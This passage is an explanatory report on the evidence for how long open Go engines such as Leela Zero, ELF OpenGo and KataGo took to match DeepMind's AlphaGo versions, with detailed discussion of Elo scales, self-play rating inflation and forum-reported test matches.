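# How long open Go engines took to match AlphaGo: the evidence and its reliability

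## The programs, their dates and what it means to match them

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more of the board than the other. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. DeepMind built stronger versions over the next two years and wrote papers about them, but it never released a program that anyone else could run. Outsiders rebuilt the method from the papers. Their best-known programs are Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and KataGo. All three are open engines, which are Go programs whose code and trained network anyone can download and run.

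The usual estimate that open engines took one to two years to match AlphaGo is an inference, because no version of AlphaGo ever played any of them. The estimate varies considerably depending on which AlphaGo version and which test are used.

### How the programs choose a move

All of these programs pair a neural network with a tree search. Given a board position, the network estimates who will win and gives each possible move a probability, which the search uses as a shortlist. (AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat Lee Sedol, used a separate network for each task.) Both outputs are quick guesses, and the search checks them by exploring the moves that could follow.

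The search builds a tree of future positions one step at a time, and each step is a playout. Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, the paper on KataGo, gives the rule for a playout. Starting from the current position, the program walks down the tree, at each point taking the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$V(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+N(a)}$$

Here $V(a)$ is the average of the network's estimates for the positions explored after move $a$, $P(a)$ is the probability the network first gave that move, $N(a)$ is the number of playouts that have gone through it, and $N$ is the sum of $N(a)$ over all the moves at that point. The constant $c$ is 1.1 in KataGo. When the walk reaches the edge of the tree, the program adds one new position, runs the network on it, and updates the averages along the path with the new estimate.

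Suppose, with invented numbers, that the search has run 100 playouts. The move the network rates highest, with a probability of 0.5, has received 80 of them and averages 0.52, so it scores 0.52 + 0.07 = 0.59. Another move has a probability of only 0.05 and has received 4 playouts, but those average 0.55. It scores 0.55 + 0.11 = 0.66 and gets the next playout. If its average stays high, it will keep getting playouts until it has more than the first move, and in a match the program normally plays the move with the most playouts. More playouts give the search more chances to correct the network, so the same network plays better with more time or faster hardware.

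The word "rollouts" can mislead because the sources use it in two senses. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) uses it for these search steps, and KataGo's developers also count "visits". But *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) says that the program uses no rollouts, meaning fast random games played to the end, an older way of judging a position. Leela Zero's readme file uses "playouts" in that older sense too.

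A network's size is usually given as its number of blocks, the units stacked to give it depth. More blocks give better guesses but make every playout slower. Wu models the computation for one evaluation as the number of blocks times the square of the network's width, so a 40-block network needs about twice as much computation per playout as a 20-block network of the same width.

From AlphaGo Zero onward, DeepMind's programs learned without human games. The program plays itself, and training brings the network's move probabilities closer to the share of playouts each move received, and its win estimate closer to the actual result. The network plays better with search than alone, so the training targets stay slightly better than the network's own output. Some projects add gating, which means a new network replaces the old one only after winning a set share of test games. AlphaGo Zero required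 55% of 400 games and KataGo's mid-2019 run required 100 wins in 200, while AlphaZero did not use gating.

### DeepMind's versions

| Version | When it played or appeared | Main result | What DeepMind released |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Lee | 9–15 March 2016 | 4–1 against Lee Sedol | Match games; a January 2016 paper on the preceding version |
| AlphaGo Master | 29 December 2016 to 4 January 2017 online; May 2017 against Ke Jie | 60–0 online; 3–0 against Ke Jie | Match games; 50 AlphaGo-versus-AlphaGo games; a tool showing its judgement of openings |
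| AlphaGo Zero 3-day (20 blocks) | 18 October 2017 | 100–0 against AlphaGo Lee | Paper and game records |
| AlphaGo Zero 40-day (40 blocks) | 18 October 2017 | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master | Paper and game records |
| AlphaZero (20 blocks) | 5 December 2017 | 60–40 against AlphaGo Zero 3-day | Preprint, with ten sample chess games |

The October 2017 date refers to DeepMind's announcement, and the issue of *Nature* containing the paper is dated 19 October. DeepMind had sent the journal its initial findings in April, so some of the work is at least six months older than the paper.

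The 100–0 score belongs to the AlphaGo Zero network trained for 3 days, though summaries often confuse the two networks and credit it to the 40-block one, which was trained for 40 days. An engine could equal the 3-day network and still lose heavily to the 40-day one, so "as strong as AlphaGo Zero" is too vague without the number of training days.

AlphaZero is the most recent of these programs, but it hasn't been shown to be the strongest at Go. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) tested it only against the AlphaGo Zero network trained for 3 days. AlphaZero passed AlphaGo Lee after eight hours of training. They note that AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero were eventually trained for 100 times as long, and that they did not repeat that effort. The strongest Go program in these DeepMind papers is the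 AlphaGo Zero network trained for 40 days.

None of the releases in the table includes a trained network. *Reproducing AlphaZero with ELF*, a set of slides by Tian, Zitnick and colleagues on the ELF OpenGo team, sums up the AlphaGo series as "Impressive Results, No code, No model".

### The open engines

| Engine | Developer | First public release | Later dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela Zero | Gian-Carlo Pascutto and volunteers | 25 October 2017 | First network 10 November 2017; last network and server shutdown 15 February 2021 |
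| ELF OpenGo | Facebook AI Research | 2 May 2018, with a prototype trained in April | Paper on the final model February 2019 |
| KataGo | David Wu | February 2019 | Second run May–June 2019; third run December 2019 to June 2020; public distributed run since 28 November 2020 |

Leela Zero appeared a week after the AlphaGo Zero announcement. (Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the creation of its code repository to 24 October, a day before the usual release date.) According to its readme, anyone with AlphaGo Zero's weights, the numbers that make up a trained network, and a few of Google's TPU chips would have a program about as strong. But recomputing those weights would take about 1,700 years on commodity hardware. So the code caught up almost at once, and any lag in playing strength comes from training. Leela Zero's first network had a single layer. Volunteers generated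 games on their graphics cards, and its networks eventually grew to 40 blocks.

ELF OpenGo has two networks, a prototype and a final model, that need separate dates. The prototype, from April 2018, is the one that played professionals. It is available to download, but nobody can reproduce it because the team changed the code during training. Tian and colleagues estimate that the final model is about 150 Elo points stronger.

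The name KataGo covers an even wider range of strengths. The first run lasted seven days in February 2019, and KataGo's project history describes the result as at most barely superhuman. The second run lasted 19 days, and the project rates its final networks slightly above ELF's final model. The third took 157 training days and ended more than 700 Elo points above the second. The public run continued from the third, and KataGo's training site was still announcing new networks in April 2026. A claim that KataGo matched some version of AlphaGo can therefore be dated only if it specifies which network.

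The three projects were not independent. Leela Zero and ELF networks run on each other's software, and Wu points out that Leela Zero trained partly on data from ELF's networks, so Facebook's computers probably sped up its progress after May 2018. Other open engines included PhoenixGo, AQ and MiniGo, which Tian and colleagues placed at about Leela Zero's level.

### What an Elo difference means

Go programmers state differences in strength in Elo points, a system that comes from chess. A lead of $D$ points predicts a win rate for the stronger side, and a match score gives $D$ back:

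$$\text{win rate} = \frac{1}{1+10^{-D/400}} \qquad\qquad D = 400\,\log_{10}\frac{\text{wins}}{\text{losses}}$$

AlphaZero won 60 of 100 games against the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. That is 1.5 wins per loss, which corresponds to a lead of about 70 Elo points (400 × log₁₀ 1.5). A player with a 200-point lead is expected to win 76% of games, and one with a 400-point lead 91%, or ten wins for every loss.

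A hundred games give only a rough estimate of the rating gap between two programs. If one program wins 60 of them, the usual 95% margin for its win rate is about 50% to 70%, which corresponds to an Elo lead of between zero and roughly 145 points. If it wins all 100, the formula gives an infinite lead. A 100–0 score does show that the winner's true win rate is very probably above 97%, which means a lead of at least 600 points, but it can't be used to distinguish a lead of 600 from one of 1,500.

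Silver and colleagues at DeepMind print the formula with the number $e$ where the standard version has 10, which would turn the 60–40 result into 162 points. This looks like a slip of notation. They computed their ratings with a standard program, BayesElo, and the gap they published between AlphaGo Zero 40-day and AlphaGo Master is 327 points. That is close to the 363 that an 89–11 score gives in base 10 and far from the 836 it gives with $e$. The open projects use base 10. Wu converts 239 wins in 400 games to 69 points, and Tian and colleagues convert 980 wins against 18 losses to about 700.

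Only differences between ratings are meaningful, because adding 1,000 points to every player in a pool changes no prediction. A rating of 5,000 in one pool therefore cannot be compared with a rating of 1,900 in another until some player's games link the two pools. Even then, the comparison assumes that ratings are transitive, so that A's lead over B plus B's lead over C gives A's lead over C. According to KataGo's project history, KataGo's ratings, which come mostly from games among its own networks, may not carry over to other programs in this way.

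Go players also measure differences in strength with an older unit, the handicap stone, which is an extra stone that the weaker player puts on the board before the game starts. The gap is the number of stones needed to give both players an equal chance of winning. This measure still works when one side would win every game without a handicap.

### Why nobody has measured the lag directly

AlphaGo retired from competition after its games of May 2017, five months before Leela Zero existed. The head-to-head Go scores that DeepMind published for AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero all come from games against other DeepMind programs. DeepMind's programs and the open engines have therefore each played many games among themselves but none against each other. More games among the open engines cannot show how their strength compares with that of DeepMind's programs.

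A few things do connect the pools: older programs that AlphaGo played before 2016, the published game records, and human players. Facebook invited four top professionals to play ELF OpenGo's prototype, and three of them, Kim Ji-seok, Shin Jin-seo and Park Yeong-hun, had already lost to AlphaGo Master online. Because these three lost every game to both programs, their results place both far above the best humans but don't establish which was stronger.

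### Three choices behind any lag

A lag is the time from a stated DeepMind date to the date on which an open engine meets a stated test of equal strength. Starting from the AlphaGo Zero paper in October 2017 instead of the Lee Sedol match in March 2016 shortens any lag by 19 months. The lag from the match measures how long the public waited for a program of AlphaGo Lee's strength, including a long period before DeepMind published the method that the open engines copied. The lag from the paper measures how long it took to reproduce that method once it was published. For AlphaGo Master, the lag could be counted from January 2017, when DeepMind revealed who had been winning the online games, or from May 2017, when Master beat Ke Jie.

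The most direct test of whether an engine equaled AlphaGo would be an even score in a long match between them, but nobody can run one. The substitutes vary in strictness. Beating top professionals without a loss shows superhuman play, but it cannot distinguish an engine at AlphaGo Lee's level from one at the level of AlphaGo Zero 40-day. Training a network of the same size by the same recipe makes similar strength plausible without testing it. This is roughly the position of Tian and colleagues, who call their final model "arguably comparable" to DeepMind's 20-block networks and make no such claim about the 40-block one. Adding up Elo differences through shared opponents gives a numerical estimate, but it includes the error in every comparison. Under any of these tests, the engine's date can be the day its network finished training, the day the public could download it, or the day someone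 published the evidence. For ELF OpenGo's prototype, the paper appeared ten months after training.

An engine's strength depends on both its network and its search, so the same engine can match an AlphaGo version under some playing conditions and trail it under others. ELF OpenGo ran on a single graphics card both in its routine tests and against professionals, but it used 1,600 playouts per move in the tests and about 80,000 against the professionals. AlphaGo Master played most of its online games at 20 or 30 seconds a move, whereas AlphaGo Lee had two hours for each game and then a minute a move. Giving both sides the same number of playouts favours large networks, which get more computation per playout. Equal time on the same machine would remove that advantage, but nobody outside DeepMind has ever had an AlphaGo network to test this way.

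## Elo figures published by DeepMind and by the open projects

DeepMind rated the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days at 5,185 Elo. Leela Zero's public rating passed 13,000 around the end of 2018 and later reached 15,000, which puzzled the user who started the Online-Go forum thread *How strong is leela zero actually?* The two scales have different zero points, so their totals can't be compared. Gains can't be compared directly either, because 100 points on Leela Zero's curve represented perhaps 20 to 50 points of real improvement.

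### How DeepMind built its scale

The AlphaGo Zero paper, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., October 2017), gives ratings for four versions of AlphaGo. The oldest, AlphaGo Fan, beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015.

| Version | Rating | Hardware in the rating games | Lead over the version above it | Win rate that lead predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
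| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 | 176 GPUs | – | – |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | 48 TPUs | 595 | 96.8% |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | 4 TPUs | 1,119 | 99.8% |
| AlphaGo Zero 40-day | 5,185 | 4 TPUs | 327 | 86.8% |

The ratings come from a tournament in which every program had five seconds per move. The bare network of AlphaGo Zero 40-day also entered, playing its most probable move without any search. It was rated 3,055, so search accounts for about 2,100 of the full program's points.

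Games among programs give only rating differences, so the scale also needed anchors. Silver and colleagues fixed AlphaGo Fan and three older programs (Crazy Stone, Pachi and GnuGo) at their ratings from DeepMind's previous paper. They added the results of AlphaGo Fan's match against Fan Hui and AlphaGo Lee's match against Lee Sedol. Without those games, they write, AlphaGo's ratings would be "unrealistically high due to self-play bias".

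An older graph suggests how large that bias was. In March 2016, shortly after the Lee Sedol match, DeepMind showed a slide that rated AlphaGo Lee at about 4,500. *알파고 ELO Rating 이 4500??* (세상의모든계산기, 2016) relays a report that the figure came from a lecture at University College London by David Silver, AlphaGo's lead researcher. In *DeepMind give AlphaGo strength graph, and it will shock you!* (2016), a discussion on the Go forum Life in 19x19, one member noted that the slide gave AlphaGo Fan the same rating as DeepMind's previous paper. The 2017 scale also uses that rating, so AlphaGo Lee's lead over AlphaGo Fan shrank from about 1,350 points on the slide to 595 on the 2017 scale, although neither program had changed. The slide carried a warning that its ratings came from self-play.

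The lower figure, 3,739, fits the Lee Sedol match much better than 4,500. Go Ratings, a website that rates professionals, rated Lee Sedol 3,518 at the time. A program rated 4,500 would have had a 98% chance of winning all five games, and AlphaGo Lee lost one. At 3,739 its expected win rate is 78%, very close to the 80% it achieved. But this agreement is weak confirmation, because the rating was calculated partly from that match. Five games are also too few for a precise estimate, since the 95% confidence interval for the win rate after a 4–1 score runs from 28% to above 99%. AlphaGo Lee's true rating could easily be a few hundred points higher. One forum member similarly argued that the program lost its one game because of a single move far below its usual standard.

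### Checking the ratings against DeepMind's matches

Two 100-game matches provide a partial check. DeepMind ran both at the time limits of the Lee Sedol match instead of five seconds a move.

AlphaGo Zero 40-day beat AlphaGo Master 89–11, which implies a gap of 363 Elo points, with a 95% interval of roughly 255 to 470. The published gap of 327 is well within that interval. The two measurements agree despite very different thinking times, which makes this the best-supported gap on the scale.

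The other match, AlphaGo Zero 3-day's 100–0 win over AlphaGo Lee, gives only a floor of about 600 points. The exact figure comes from the win rate $p$ at which 100 straight wins would have a 5% chance:

$$p^{100} = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; p = 0.9705 \;\Rightarrow\; D = 400\,\log_{10}\frac{0.9705}{0.0295} \approx 607$$

Adding 607 to AlphaGo Lee's 3,739 puts AlphaGo Zero 3-day at 4,346 or higher.

The largest gap in the table, the 1,119 points between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Master, is not based on a long match. With a gap that size, the weaker program should win about one game in 630, and no other entrant had a rating between the two. Silver and colleagues do not report how many tournament games they ran. If AlphaGo Lee won none or almost none of its games against the two strongest programs, the results here too set only a minimum for the gap, and the exact figure would depend heavily on the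 assumptions built into the rating software.

David Silver also described this gap in handicap stones, in a talk during the Ke Jie match in May 2017. *New version of AlphaGo self-trained and much more efficient* (Okun, 2017) reports him as saying that AlphaGo Master could give AlphaGo Lee three stones, AlphaGo Lee could give AlphaGo Fan three, and AlphaGo Fan could give four to earlier programs such as Zen and Crazy Stone. The steps from Fan to Lee and from Lee to Master are therefore equal in stones, but the second is nearly twice as large in Elo, at 373 points per stone against 198.

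Self-play bias in the upper gap could explain the mismatch, because the 2017 scale includes no human results above AlphaGo Lee. But there may be no real mismatch, since Elo measures win rates and does not rise in step with stones, as jlt pointed out in another Life in 19x19 thread, *AlphaZero paper published in journal Science*. A perfect player would have an enormous rating and still couldn't give a human 359 stones. Silver also cautioned that these stones do not necessarily convert into human handicaps. Professionals at the event suggested that this is because AlphaGo plays slackly when it is ahead, so a version that starts with three extra stones may let its opponent catch up. If so, the three-stone figure overstates the difference in strength.

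### Where AlphaGo Zero 3-day belongs

The strength of AlphaGo Zero's 3-day version affects the estimate of the lag because ELF OpenGo's developers compared their final model with it. If this version was about as strong as AlphaGo Master, an engine that matched one also matched the other. DeepMind's papers plot the 3-day version's rating on graphs but don't give a number, and people who measured the graphs got very different values.

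In December 2018, Uberdude, a strong British amateur who often posted about computer Go, put AlphaGo Zero 3-day at around 4,350 Elo and AlphaZero at about 4,500, and concluded that both were weaker than AlphaGo Master. In a later thread, *MuZero beats AlphaZero*, another member measured the graph in the AlphaZero preprint and got 4,884 for AlphaGo Zero 3-day and 4,980 for AlphaZero, which would make both slightly stronger than AlphaGo Master.

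Careless measurement probably doesn't explain a disagreement of more than 500 points, since the member who got 4,980 for AlphaZero also got 4,987 from a different DeepMind paper. But rough readings can be off by a couple of hundred points. In the text description of the rating graph on its announcement page, DeepMind (2017) puts AlphaGo Lee at about 3,500 and AlphaGo Master at about 4,750, which are 239 and 108 points below the printed ratings.

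More likely, the two readers used different graphs. The AlphaGo Zero paper plots the three-day run at 0.4 seconds a move, while the AlphaZero preprint gave each player one second. The member who measured the second graph warned that such conditions differ from paper to paper. AlphaGo Master's rating of 4,858 was based on five seconds a move, which neither graph used.

AlphaGo Zero 3-day beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0. Its chance of doing so would have been about 5% with a rating of 4,350 and 87% with a rating of 4,884. The lower reading therefore looks too low for a program playing at match speed, but the sweep doesn't establish the higher one, since even a rating of 4,600 would have given it about an even chance. AlphaGo Zero 3-day could have been level with AlphaGo Master or a few hundred points behind, so an engine that equaled AlphaGo Zero 3-day may not have equaled Master.

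### Leela Zero's curve

Leela Zero's Elo scale sets random play at zero. Whenever a new network beat the current one by a large enough margin, the project converted the match score into Elo and added it to the running total. In *What is the Elo scale used by Leela Zero?* (2018), chut asked how a program rated 12,000 could be compared with AlphaGo Master, rated about 4,700. The replies include an unusually clear measurement of how much the scale overstated gains in strength.

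The measurement was possible because the project also ran test matches against ELF OpenGo's prototype network, which never changed. After each match, the server calculated ELF's rating by adding the lead implied by ELF's win rate to Leela Zero's current rating. Uberdude collected the results.

| Date in 2018 | Leela Zero network | Its rating | ELF's win rate | Rating this gave ELF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
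| 4 May | about #130 | 10,730 | 93% | 11,198 |
| 20 May | #141 | 11,185 | 90% | 11,560 |
| 29 July | #157 (15 blocks) | 11,806 | 72.5% | 11,974 |
| 30 July | #159 (20 blocks) | 11,844 | 79.5% | 12,080 |
| 25 August | #172 (20 blocks) | 12,236 | 69.7% | 12,382 |

Between 4 May and 30 July, ELF's rating rose by 882 points although its network did not change. Another member, Vargo, calculated that on these figures the July ELF should beat the identical May ELF in 99.38% of games.

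Leela Zero's own rating rose by 1,114 points over the same period. Uberdude subtracted ELF's spurious 882, which leaves a real gain of 232 points, about a fifth of the total. Extending the calculation to 25 August gives nearly the same share, 322 points out of 1,506. But the result depends on the end date. Stopping one day earlier, on 29 July, gives 300 points out of 1,076, so the rating overstates the gain by a factor of about three and a half rather than five. The network from 30 July, #159, was also rated 38 points above the previous day's #157 but did worse against ELF.

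From the same data, Uberdude estimated that Leela Zero would need a rating of about 13,000 just to match ELF's prototype, though he admitted that such extrapolation is dodgy. If the estimate was about right, passing 13,000 was a sign that Leela Zero was catching up with another open engine. It was not direct evidence of how Leela Zero compared with the 5,185 on DeepMind's scale.

A second test needs no outside engine. Vargo (2018), in *LZ's progression*, listed eleven successive promotions between 22 April and 14 May 2018, with the score of each new network against its predecessor. The newest network won 232–192, and the one before it won 235–193. Vargo multiplied the odds from all the matches and calculated that the newest network should beat the oldest 93.24% of the time. When Vargo ran that match, the newest network won 78–22.

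The chain predicted a gain of 456 Elo points, but the match showed a gain of 220, with a 95% interval of about 140 to 300. The curve therefore showed roughly twice the true gain. The top of the interval is far below 456, so the difference is unlikely to be explained by the match having only 100 games, which Vargo wondered might be too few.

### Why adding up small gains exaggerates

The test for promotion accounts for much of the excess. Leela Zero, like AlphaGo Zero, promoted a new network only if it won at least 55% of about 400 games. A 55% win rate corresponds to 35 Elo points, so each promotion added at least about that much to the curve, whatever the network's real improvement.

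Some promoted networks had not improved at all. In 400 games between equal players, each side wins 200 on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{400 \times 0.5 \times 0.5} = 10$. A candidate needed 220 wins for promotion, which is two standard deviations above the average. A candidate only as strong as the current network would reach 220 about 2.6% of the time (in chut's thread, jlt put the chance at one in 39). The project tested many candidates, and those that failed did not lower the rating curve. A member called moha said that even if a bug made every network play at random, the rating would still climb, because a lucky network would pass now and then.

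Luck also inflates the credit of networks that really are better. A candidate that is truly 20 points stronger than the current network should win about 211 games out of 400, so it passes only about one time in five. When it does pass, it has had a lucky match, and its average credit is about 44 points. The eleven networks in Vargo's chain received about 41 points each, but the direct match implies a true gain of about 20 each. Selection by the gate could explain that whole discrepancy.

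A listing from August 2019, which a member copied into *LZ's progression*, shows a lucky win rate falling as more games were played. The server marked one candidate as passed with 390 wins in 708 games (55.08%), but also marked the same pairing as failed with 498 wins in 923 games (53.95%). If the longer count includes the shorter one, the candidate won 108 of the last 215 games, almost exactly half.

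But Tian and colleagues trained ELF OpenGo's final model without a gate and still found that self-play Elo was inflated. They give two reasons. A network's self-play Elo rises whenever it beats the network just before it, even if it would lose to an older one. The total also depends on how many comparisons the chain contains.

To show the second effect, they rated the same training run twice, comparing networks every 25,000 training steps the first time and every 50,000 the second. Over the full 1.5 million steps, the comparisons formed a chain of about 60 links the first time and about 30 the second. The longer chain gave higher ratings for the same networks.

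Tian and colleagues attribute this to the Elo formula, which converts win rates to points along a curve that gets steeper towards 100%. Suppose a network's true win rate is 75%, worth 191 points, and two noisy matches give 65% and 85%. Those results convert to 108 and 301 points, which average 204, so the Elo estimate is too high even though the average win rate is correct. The effect is tiny for win rates near 55%, so it can explain little of Leela Zero's excess.

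To fix the first problem, they used Nash averaging, a rating method based on a full tournament, in this case among the networks saved every 50,000 steps. The method finds a mixture of networks, for example 60% of one and 40% of another, that no single network can beat on average. This mixture is a Nash equilibrium, and each network's rating is its average result against it, in log-odds. A network that beats its predecessor but can no longer beat older ones gets a poor rating. ELF OpenGo lost strength in this way between 300,000 and 400,000 steps, and the drop appeared in its Nash ratings but not in its self-play Elo.

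Another reason to expect inflation is Bill Spight's argument, in chut's thread, that successive versions of Leela Zero share the same weaknesses. They can keep getting better at beating each other without fixing the faults that a different program exploits. The two tests of Leela Zero's curve fit this idea. The exaggeration was about twofold when the opponent was an older Leela Zero and between three and a half and fivefold when it was ELF. This isn't firm evidence, because one of the tests was a single match of 100 games and the two tests covered partly different dates.

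Pachi's author, whose program was one of DeepMind's anchors, had given a similar warning in the 2016 thread about the AlphaGo slide. He said that a version that wins 75% of games against its predecessor may win only 52% against a third-party opponent of reference strength. These win rates correspond to Elo differences of 191 and 14 points. He guessed that the discrepancy would be smaller for very strong programs.

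In principle, chaining results can also understate a gap in strength. In Vargo's thread, a member called dfan invented a game in which the higher random number wins. Alice draws from 1 to 100, Bob from 51 to 150 and Carol from 101 to 200. Bob beats Alice about 87% of the time, and Carol beats Bob equally often. Chaining these results gives Carol a 98% chance of beating Alice, but Carol always wins. So the upward error in Leela Zero's curve comes from how the project selected and compared its networks, and another chain of engines need not have an error of the same size.

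Leela Zero did keep improving. *LZ's progression* reports that #200, a 40-block network, beat #157 by 17–3 in a match Vargo ran at equal time. That score implies a gap of about 300 Elo points, though with 20 games the plausible range is 100 to 500. Progress then slowed. In June 2019 a member reported extensive tests that put the true gain since #174 at about 5 points per network. If those networks passed the ordinary promotion gate, the curve credited each with around 35 points or more, about seven times the gain found in the tests. Members also suspected that #227 had been promoted by mistake.

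No single conversion factor can turn Leela Zero's rating into a DeepMind one, because the inflation in Leela Zero's rating varied by period and by opponent. The chain of ratings back to random play also had well over a hundred links.

### Counting training games instead

Some users tried to place Leela Zero on DeepMind's scale without using its rating at all. In the *Leela Zero progress thread* on the Online-Go forum, someone asked where a Leela Zero rated 13,400 stood among the AlphaGo versions. A member called mark5000 answered that it was probably near AlphaGo Master. Leela Zero had played 11.4 million training games, and mark5000 looked up that number on DeepMind's graph of AlphaGo Zero 40-day's progress. (Uberdude had counted 11 million in early December 2018, so the exchange probably dates from around the end of that year.)

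The Leela Zero readme describes the program as a "fairly faithful reimplementation" of AlphaGo Zero and lists one small change to the network's input. As far as the method goes, it is therefore reasonable to expect equal numbers of games to give about equal strength, if both programs learn at the same rate per game.

Another member correctly objected that the graph's horizontal axis shows days. AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games in 40 days, or about 725,000 a day, so it took nearly 16 days to play 11.4 million. By reading the graph at 11.4, mark5000 compared Leela Zero with an AlphaGo Zero that had played only about 8.3 million games. Reading the axis correctly would put Leela Zero higher.

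The same member's other objection is stronger. Leela Zero had also trained on ELF's games, so its own game count omits some of its training data. Other differences put Leela Zero at a disadvantage. Its early games came from very small networks that the project enlarged in steps, whereas AlphaGo Zero 40-day had 40 blocks from its first game. A participant in the thread complained that ladders, long forced chases across the board that human beginners learn to read, still ruined some games even for Leela Zero's 40-block networks. Tian and colleagues found that ELF never fully mastered ladders either, and AlphaGo Zero learned them late.

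DeepMind's and Facebook's figures show that the number of training games predicts strength poorly. AlphaGo Zero 3-day played 4.9 million training games. AlphaZero, with a network of the same depth, played about 21 million, if we use Tian and colleagues' ratio of 30 games per training step, but it finished only about 70 Elo points ahead. ELF OpenGo's final model took about 20 million games, and its developers claimed only that it was roughly as strong as those two networks.

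Leela Zero's 11.4 million games are therefore consistent with a strength equal to AlphaGo Master's or well below it. The reply in the other Online-Go thread places Leela Zero "somewhere around AlphaGo Master level" but cites no games against any opponent.

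## Matches between the open engines

Anyone with a good graphics card could play Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and KataGo against one another, and users did so constantly. In these matches, ELF was far ahead in May 2018. By early 2019 Leela Zero had overtaken ELF if both searched the same number of positions, but it probably took most of another year to overtake ELF with equal thinking time. KataGo narrowly overtook ELF in June 2019 and passed Leela Zero in early 2020.

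### ELF's lead in 2018

Tian and colleagues played ELF's prototype against Leela Zero's network of 25 April 2018, then the strongest open opponent, with 50 seconds a move for each side. ELF won 980 games and lost 18, a lead of about 700 Elo points, with a 95% interval of roughly 610 to 790.

The prototype had a smaller lead, about 450 points, in the Leela Zero server's early May match, which was played at equal visits. Software may explain part of the difference, because ELF's own engine can send positions to the graphics card in batches. Leela Zero had promoted a few networks in the meantime, but they can't have gained 250 points. Network size doesn't explain the difference either, because ELF's network was larger and slower (20 blocks against 15), which should have hurt it at equal time.

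By late July Leela Zero was much closer to ELF. A forum member called Vargo ran three 20-game matches at equal time between the ELF prototype and #157, Leela Zero's strongest 15-block network, and reported them in *LZ's progression*. ELF won 13–7, 13–7 and 12–8. Its 38 wins in 60 games correspond to a lead of about 95 Elo points, though the true lead could be anywhere from 10 to 200.

Facebook then released a stronger ELF network. In early August Vargo tested it against Leela Zero #160 on a single GTX 1080 card, with five minutes per side for the whole game, and ELF won 18–2. Users often quoted this score, but it comes from only 20 games. The 95% interval for ELF's win rate is 68% to 99%, which corresponds to a lead of 130 to 770 Elo points.

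The choice of opponent also means that 18–2 probably overstates ELF's lead over the best Leela Zero network of that month. Leela Zero had just moved from 15 blocks to 20, and its first 20-block networks were too slow to do well in timed games. In other matches Vargo posted in *LZ's progression*, the old #157 beat #161 by 39 games to 11 and #163 by 16 to 4, even though the server rated #163 higher.

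The new network, which Vargo called "ELF2", was probably an intermediate release and not ELF v2, the final model of February 2019. Leela Zero's users numbered ELF's releases from zero, and in a later match in *LZ's progression* Vargo used "elf2" in the file names for a network that the post calls ELF v1. If so, the 18–2 score can't be used to date anything about the final model. In that later match, ELF v1 beat Leela Zero #184 by 14–6.

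### Leela Zero catches up

Leela Zero's 40-block networks ended ELF's lead at equal visits. Network #200 won 66.5% of its games against ELF v1, a lead of about 120 Elo points. When Facebook released its final ELF model in February 2019, the Leela Zero project tested it against #204 at 1,600 visits a move. #204 won 60–34, excluding two games in which a volunteer's computer had probably used the wrong settings. That score gives a lead of about 100 points, with an interval of 30 to 180. Uberdude, in *Elf OpenGo paper released*, was not surprised, because at equal visits the 40-block network was probably using more than twice as much time as ELF's 20-block network.

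At equal time, ELF was still ahead. Vargo and another member, nbc44, ran matches in March 2019 and reported them in *LZ's progression*. In some matches each side had 60 seconds a move, while in others ELF had 3,201 visits to Leela Zero's 1,601 as a substitute for equal time. That ratio fits nbc44's logs, in which ELF searched about twice as many positions per second. ELF beat Leela Zero network #211 by 22–5. Against #213 and #214 it won 127 of 216 games, a lead of about 60 Elo points with an interval of 15 to 110.

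The best data come from May 2019, when nbc44 ran seven matches of 400 games each and posted the results in *LZ's progression*. Leela Zero always had 1,600 visits a move, while ELF's final model had between 1,600 and 2,400. Each lead in the table has a margin of error of about 35 points.

| Leela Zero network | ELF's visits per move | Leela Zero's score | Leela Zero's lead in Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
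| #224 | 1,600 | 249–151 | +87 |
| #224 | 2,000 | 212–188 | +21 |
| #225 | 2,000 | 207–193 | +12 |
| #226 | 2,000 | 212–188 | +21 |
| #225 | 2,200 | 172–228 | −49 |
| #226 | 2,200 | 196–204 | −7 |
| #224 | 2,400 | 180–220 | −35 |

ELF needed about 25% to 40% more visits than Leela Zero to match it. Equal time gave ELF about 100% more, so it should have been ahead under that condition. nbc44 did not test 3,200 visits, but the matches with #224 imply that each doubling of ELF's visits was worth about 200 points. If that trend held, both #224 and #226 would be about 120 points behind ELF at equal time. However, one user in the same thread reported that ELF with 5,000 visits seemed weaker than #226 with 2,500, but called this an initial observation and gave no score.

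Leela Zero was improving too slowly to close such a gap quickly. In a 400-game match from late August 2019, which a member copied into *LZ's progression*, #240 beat #230 by 233–167, a gain of 58 Elo points over ten networks. At that rate, Leela Zero would have needed about 20 more networks after #226 to match ELF's final model at equal time, and it reached #246 only after the August match. So autumn 2019 is a reasonable guess for when it matched ELF at equal time. It could have been later, because gains against an older Leela Zero tend to overstate gains against other programs.

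### KataGo's tournament with Leela Zero and ELF

KataGo's first run, in February 2019, did not reach the strength of either rival. In the first version of the KataGo paper, Wu rated the run's final network at 767 and Leela Zero #130 at 774 in a tournament at 800 visits a move. In a separate match at 6,400 visits, KataGo won 226 of 500 games. Leela Zero had reached #130 by about the beginning of May 2018, so KataGo was about nine months behind it.

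For the second run, of May and June 2019, Wu made a larger comparison that put all three engines on one scale. It included roughly every fifth Leela Zero network from #30 to #225, snapshots of KataGo from throughout its training, and ELF's final model running on Leela Zero's engine. Every player searched 1,600 visits per move and chose its first 20 moves with a little randomness to vary the openings.

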